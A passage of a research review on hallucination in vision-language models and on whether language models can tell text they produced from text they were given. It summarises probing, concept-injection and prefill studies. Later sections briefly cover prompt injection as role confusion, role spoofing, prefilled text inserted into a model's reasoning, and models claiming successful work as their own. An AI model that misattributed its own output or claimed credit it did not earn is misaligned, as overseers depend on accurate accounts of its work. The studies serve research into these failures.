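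Training can also fix how much weight a model gives an input, regardless of how reliable that input is. Xie and Alanwar gave a robot controller legible instructions that conflicted with the task its surroundings suggested. The controller followed the instructions 97% of the time in scenes where only the instruction had identified the task during training, but at most 1% of the time in scenes where the layout had been enough to identify it. A second controller, trained differently, followed them 28% of the time in the latter scenes, so redundancy in training doesn't always make a model ignore an input completely.

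Even when less reliable input has less influence on a model's answer, the model may contain no estimate of reliability. A blurred picture may shift the answer less because it produces a weaker signal, without anything in the model representing the blur. A stricter test would look for an internal signal that tracks blur regardless of what the picture shows, change that signal while keeping the picture the same, and check whether the prior's influence on the answer changes. None of these experiments did this, so they support the precision account as a description of behaviour but do not show whether the model has a precision setting that could go wrong.

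### Registered inside, missing from the answer

In several studies, the model's hidden states contained the right information but its answer was still wrong. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* masked objects in pictures and trained probes to tell whether each object was visible. The probes were right more than 95% of the time, so the paper attributes the bias mainly to the final step that turns hidden states into words.

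In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models images such as a blue banana, which the models sometimes called yellow. A model's hidden states for the blue banana differed from those for a normal one by about as much when it answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Probes could read the colour a tenth of the way through the network, about equally well in both cases. Across seven models, success correlated at 0.85 with how far the visible colour led the expected one at the last layer, compared with 0.20 for how strongly the colour was encoded.

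Their interventions are less conclusive. Replacing the hidden states for the blue banana with those from a picture of a yellow one changed between 60% and 84% of answers to the usual colour. But the second picture actually showed yellow, so the result shows that the hidden states carry colour, not that expectation caused the original errors. Steering towards the visible colour raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points.

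*FADE* (2026) traces the override to feed-forward layers 16 to 22. These layers pushed towards the right answer when the model answered correctly and away from it when the model hallucinated, while attention pushed towards it in both cases. The comparison rests on 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Some part of the model must push towards a wrong answer whenever the model gives one, so this pattern alone does not show that expectations outweighed the input.

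The most complete case concerns safety on building sites. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) edited pictures to make 355 pairs, with the same worker close to an excavator in one picture and well clear of it in the other, and asked two models whether the worker was in danger. Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised a false alarm in 74% of the scenes with a distant worker and InternVL3.5-8B in all of them. Removing the worker cut Qwen's rate to 11%, so its alarms depended mostly on a worker and an excavator appearing together. Adding a worker anywhere in the scene changed Qwen's danger score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close to the excavator.

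Both models had nevertheless encoded the distance. A probe separated near from far scenes with a score of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL (guessing would score 0.5), while the models' own danger scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63. Ablating heads or neurons did not remove the bias, nor did ordinary steering. Zhou then steered Qwen only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then correctly judged 58% of safe scenes to be safe, up from 36%, and still caught the same share of dangerous scenes. Moving the threshold could not achieve as good a result.

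A stricter threshold for answering "danger" did not recover all the information in Qwen's hidden states, which suggests that the model was not merely too ready to give that answer. Evidence about distance lost influence between the hidden states and the answer, which is a late form of misweighting. The strict precision account requires expectation to change the content, whereas here the content remained readable and the answer was biased.

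The monitoring account gets little support either. It requires a judgment about whether some content is real, but the probes found the content itself, an absent object or a distant worker. The errors look most like the effect of a prior that enters at the decision, where an overweighted expectation and a lowered criterion are hardest to tell apart.

Machines would probably show this pattern whichever fault they had. As Luthra points out, most current models are feed-forward, so later layers can't send predictions back to correct earlier ones. An expectation that forms late in such a network can't change how earlier layers represent the picture, though in a brain it might. Finding the right colour in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against the precision account. The states just before the answer matter more, and Zhou's probe did get worse at reading the distance in Qwen's last layers.

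### Or never registered at all

A model can also hallucinate because its encoder represented the image incorrectly, in which case neither account is needed. Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, on the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered incorrectly. CLIP matched the image to the object's name correctly 83% of the time, so they concluded that the fault lies mainly in the language model.

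If a "positive" case means that the object was present, as is usual, the encoder test's precision of 84% and recall of 98% imply that LLaVA-1.5 had missed a real object in about 82 of every 100 failures. It had invented an object in only about 18, and CLIP correctly rejected about three of those. For objects that were not there, the encoder test therefore supports the opposite conclusion. The imbalance also affects Ren and colleagues' comparison of predictions with and without the picture, which apparently used the same failures. It also means that a higher POPE score may partly reflect fewer missed objects.

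*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on POPE more broadly. CLIP was right 83.33% of the time, against 91.33% for LLaVA, and the paper concludes that the encoder itself hallucinates. But LLaVA gets its image information only from CLIP, so its better score means that CLIP's output contains information that the matching test misses. Failing that test therefore doesn't prove that the encoder missed something.

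*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined LLaVA's internal states as it described a picture of a skateboarder and mentioned a bench that was not there. Before the model had written about a bench, a probe assigned a high probability to one at some of the image tokens. The error may have begun in perception, as the paper suggests. However, the probe itself could also have learned that skateboarders and benches often appear together, and this is only one picture.

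Researchers could use contrastive decoding to sort such errors one at a time. If the picture lowered the probability of a bench but not by enough, counting the picture's contribution twice should make the bench less likely, whereas if the encoder had mistaken something for a bench, the same correction should make it more likely. Average gains on a benchmark don't show this difference, so researchers would need to report which hallucinations the correction removed and which it made more likely.

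## Can language models tell what they produced from what they were given?

In psychology, reality monitoring concerns where information came from. Checking whether a model knows a fact doesn't settle that question, and neither does the weight it gives a picture. Late in a long conversation, for example, a chatbot may need to work out whether a date came from the user or from its own earlier guess. If it gets this wrong, it may treat the guess as something the user told it.

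### Words supplied and words invented

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave models a word-pair task that psychologists use with people. On half the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received one word and filled in the second with a word of its own. It then judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

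In the first experiment, the source question came immediately after each pair, and every model correctly identified every word it had made up. Accuracy on supplied words varied much more. When each step had its own turn in the conversation, Llama 3.3 got 100% of them right, while the smallest Gemma got 48%.

The perfect score is weak evidence of monitoring. The blank was still in the prompt, so a model could answer by checking for one. A model that always answered "internal" would also get a perfect score on its own words, and most of the models favored that answer.

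Many of the errors on supplied words began before the source question. Sometimes a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which Ranjan and his co-authors call a reading hallucination. The smallest Gemma did this on 63% of supplied words when it had to do every step in a single reply. Reading hallucinations were the strongest predictor of source errors. For correctly copied words, the statistical analysis predicted at least 91% accuracy for every model with a reliable estimate.

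If a model receives "bed" and "sleep", writes "pillow" and then answers "internal", the experiment counts this as an error because the second word was supplied. But the model did produce "pillow" itself, so its monitoring may have worked. Because the task makes the model write the word down, the researchers can see whether the word was already wrong before the model judged its source.

Copying can also improve while attribution gets worse, which is hard to explain if a single fault causes both kinds of error. Giving each step its own turn cut the smallest Gemma's reading hallucinations from 63% to 10%, but its accuracy in attributing the words it had copied correctly fell from 100% to 53.5%.

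Reading hallucinations could occur when expectation overrides input. They were slightly rarer when the two words were closely related, as one would expect if the supplied word was then closer to the model's own prediction. But splitting up the steps had a much larger effect, so many of the hallucinations may have occurred because the model had to follow instructions for both copying and inventing words and confused the two.

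### After a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. Each question showed only the first word of a pair and asked where the second had come from. In half the runs, the model received feedback after every response. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates calculated from the averages, and a positive $c$ means a tendency to answer "external".

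| Condition | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Feedback | 57% | 57% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Both together | 66% | 48% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute their own words to the user, which is also the more common mistake in people. On average, feedback removed this bias but did not make the models better at telling the two sources apart, so its effect looks like little more than a shift in criterion, though Ranjan and colleagues interpret it as more than that.

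Results varied widely between models. Without feedback, most had a $d'$ near zero, but Llama 3.3 reached 2.0 on the shorter lists. One version of the larger Gemma attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. On average, the models were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Without feedback, accuracy on supplied words was 79% when the model had copied the word correctly and 68% when it had not. With feedback, accuracy was slightly lower for correctly copied words (53%) than for the others (59%), so reading hallucinations no longer explain the errors. The model often got a word's source wrong even when it had read the word correctly.

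That still doesn't show that a monitor failed. The conversation, blanks included, remained part of the model's input, so the answer was there to look up. The model may have failed to find the right pair, or found it and misjudged it. (The researchers also left the maximum input length at the software's default. If a conversation outgrew it, the earliest pairs may have dropped out.)

The smallest Gemma's results show how little can be learned about the cause of errors from a model's answers alone. With feedback on the shorter lists, its $d'$ fell to −0.95, which for an unbiased model means about 32% correct. Repeating the answer that the feedback had just given would score about 44%. The model was wrong so consistently that it probably had some information about the source but attached it to the wrong answer. Its content and its internal label could both have been right. Ranjan and colleagues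 recorded only what the models wrote, and they leave the search for a mechanism to researchers who can examine the models' internals.

### Planted thoughts

With concept injection, the kind of steering Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used, the researcher knows the source of a signal because she put it there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether they noticed one.

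Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Very strong injections sometimes made the model describe something in its surroundings. After an injection of "dust", it wrote of "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust".

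Lindsey then tested whether models confuse an injected concept with text they are reading. The model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept at the same positions, and was asked either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

So the injected concept did not overwrite the text. However, each question specified which source to report. Lindsey suggests that the two requests may activate different attention heads, one set retrieving the text and the other a more abstract state. A model that works this way could pass the test without representing the difference between a thought and a sentence.

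Singh and colleagues came closer to testing this distinction directly. After finding that models mistook suggestive prompts for tampering, they asked models to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt, and neither. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B also failed. All three had largely reproduced Lindsey's result when the only options were an injection or nothing. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

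Other replications distinguish noticing an injection from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the two abilities in Gemma 3 27B to largely different layers. An injection suppresses the "gate" features that by default make the model answer that it detects nothing, much as a familiar name suppresses Haiku's default refusal.

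The same paper reports that ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. It concludes that the model normally underuses its ability to detect injections. But if the true rate of false alarms before ablation was about one in a thousand, which could easily be measured as 0%, a lower criterion for saying "yes" would explain the whole change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly warns that injections can push models towards "yes", although Lindsey's unrelated questions partly control for this.

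### Words put in the model's mouth

Some chatbots let the user prefill the model's reply, meaning write the beginning of it. Lindsey asked models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, Opus 4.1 usually apologised and called it an accident.

Lindsey then added the concept of bread to the model's activity at the sentence before the reply. The model apologised less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding an unrelated concept was less effective, and adding bread *after* the reply did not work. The judgement therefore depends partly on what was active before the word appeared, as it would if the model consulted a record of its intentions.

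This effect was strongest just past the middle of the network. The layer that worked best for noticing injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, had no effect here. If both abilities are forms of monitoring, they do not seem to rely on the same mechanism.

Accepting someone else's word as one's own is the reverse of the mistake Bentall proposed to explain hallucinations. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, produced both mistakes in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether the beginning of its answer had been prefilled. When the model had chosen the food freely, it correctly answered no. The researchers then replaced its stored activity for the question with activity from a question about haggis, and the model reported that the answer it had written itself had been prefilled. The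 replacement had this effect for all eight topics they tried, but for three of them it failed when it began with the first word of the answer.

The reverse patch made the model accept prefilled text as its own. On five topics, the model had initially given a probability of 56% to 99% that the text was prefilled. A matching patch cut that probability to below 1% on four of the topics and to 16% on the fifth.

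Both patches worked even when applied after the answer was complete. They changed the verdict but not the answer or the activity that had accompanied it, so content and label were separable, as the monitoring account requires. The false alarm is also a fair machine analogue of inner speech that seems to belong to someone else, because the model labelled its own words as not its own when they no longer matched its record.

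But the record may not be an intention, because the patch replaced everything the model had stored about the question. If the question appears to be about haggis and the answer is about pizza, an outside reader would also suspect that something was wrong. Lindsey's experiment is better controlled because it planted only one concept, and Lindsey checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence. Even so, the planted concept might have made the sentence seem like one that would bring bread to mind.

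Asvin G. and Lindsey found a second sign of authorship. Each of five models was more certain of the next word when reading its own text than another model's. This greater certainty seems to depend partly on an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was, much as people have been proposed to recognise their inner speech because they predict it well. Yet the model's explicit verdict on authorship did not use that signal. The part of the patch within the representations of surprise and uncertainty did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect.

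### Reading the labels

A chat transcript labels who wrote each turn, so a model could answer most questions about source by reading the labels. A perfect score on such questions might therefore show only that the model can read labels.

In practice, models also identify the speaker by style. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes tracking speakers by the markers around a message from tracking them by its content. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when markers and style conflict, style has more influence on the model's internal representation of the speaker. Relying on style is closer to Johnson and Raye's account, in which people infer a memory's source from its qualities.

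Prefilling makes the label useless, because the inserted text is labelled as the model's own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences on trivial questions, such as whether to choose indie or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions and never disowned text it had written itself. With the most helpful prompt, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

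Much of language models' ability to tell what they produced from what they were given seems to come from surface cues. Claude models were much more likely to recognise inserted reasoning as inserted when another model had rephrased it, and less likely when it imitated the target model's own replies. In longer transcripts, Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work well on programming tasks but was near chance on ordinary chats. It also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. An outside reader who knew a model's habits could use the same cues without access to its past states.

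Hidden states contain information about authorship. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use them to separate model-written news summaries from human-written ones. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) removed a direction associated with claims of authorship. The model's probability of claiming a text fell from about 50% to under 30%, whether or not it had written the text. Removing the direction therefore changed the model's bias toward claiming authorship, but this does not show that the model uses the direction to distinguish its own texts from others.

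A better test would combine this kind of intervention with the delayed word-pair task. The researcher would find an internal signal that distinguishes supplied words from invented ones, then swap it between two pairs while leaving the words and the transcript unchanged. If its answers followed the swap, the model would be using a stored record of the source instead of rereading the transcript.

The same signal could help explain natural errors. Monitoring would be at fault if the model had copied a word correctly but its source signal was wrong. If the signal was right but the answer was wrong, as may have happened in the smallest Gemma, the error would have arisen after monitoring. To rule out a response bias, the researcher should also check whether a model that now attributes its own guess to the user relies more on that guess in later answers.
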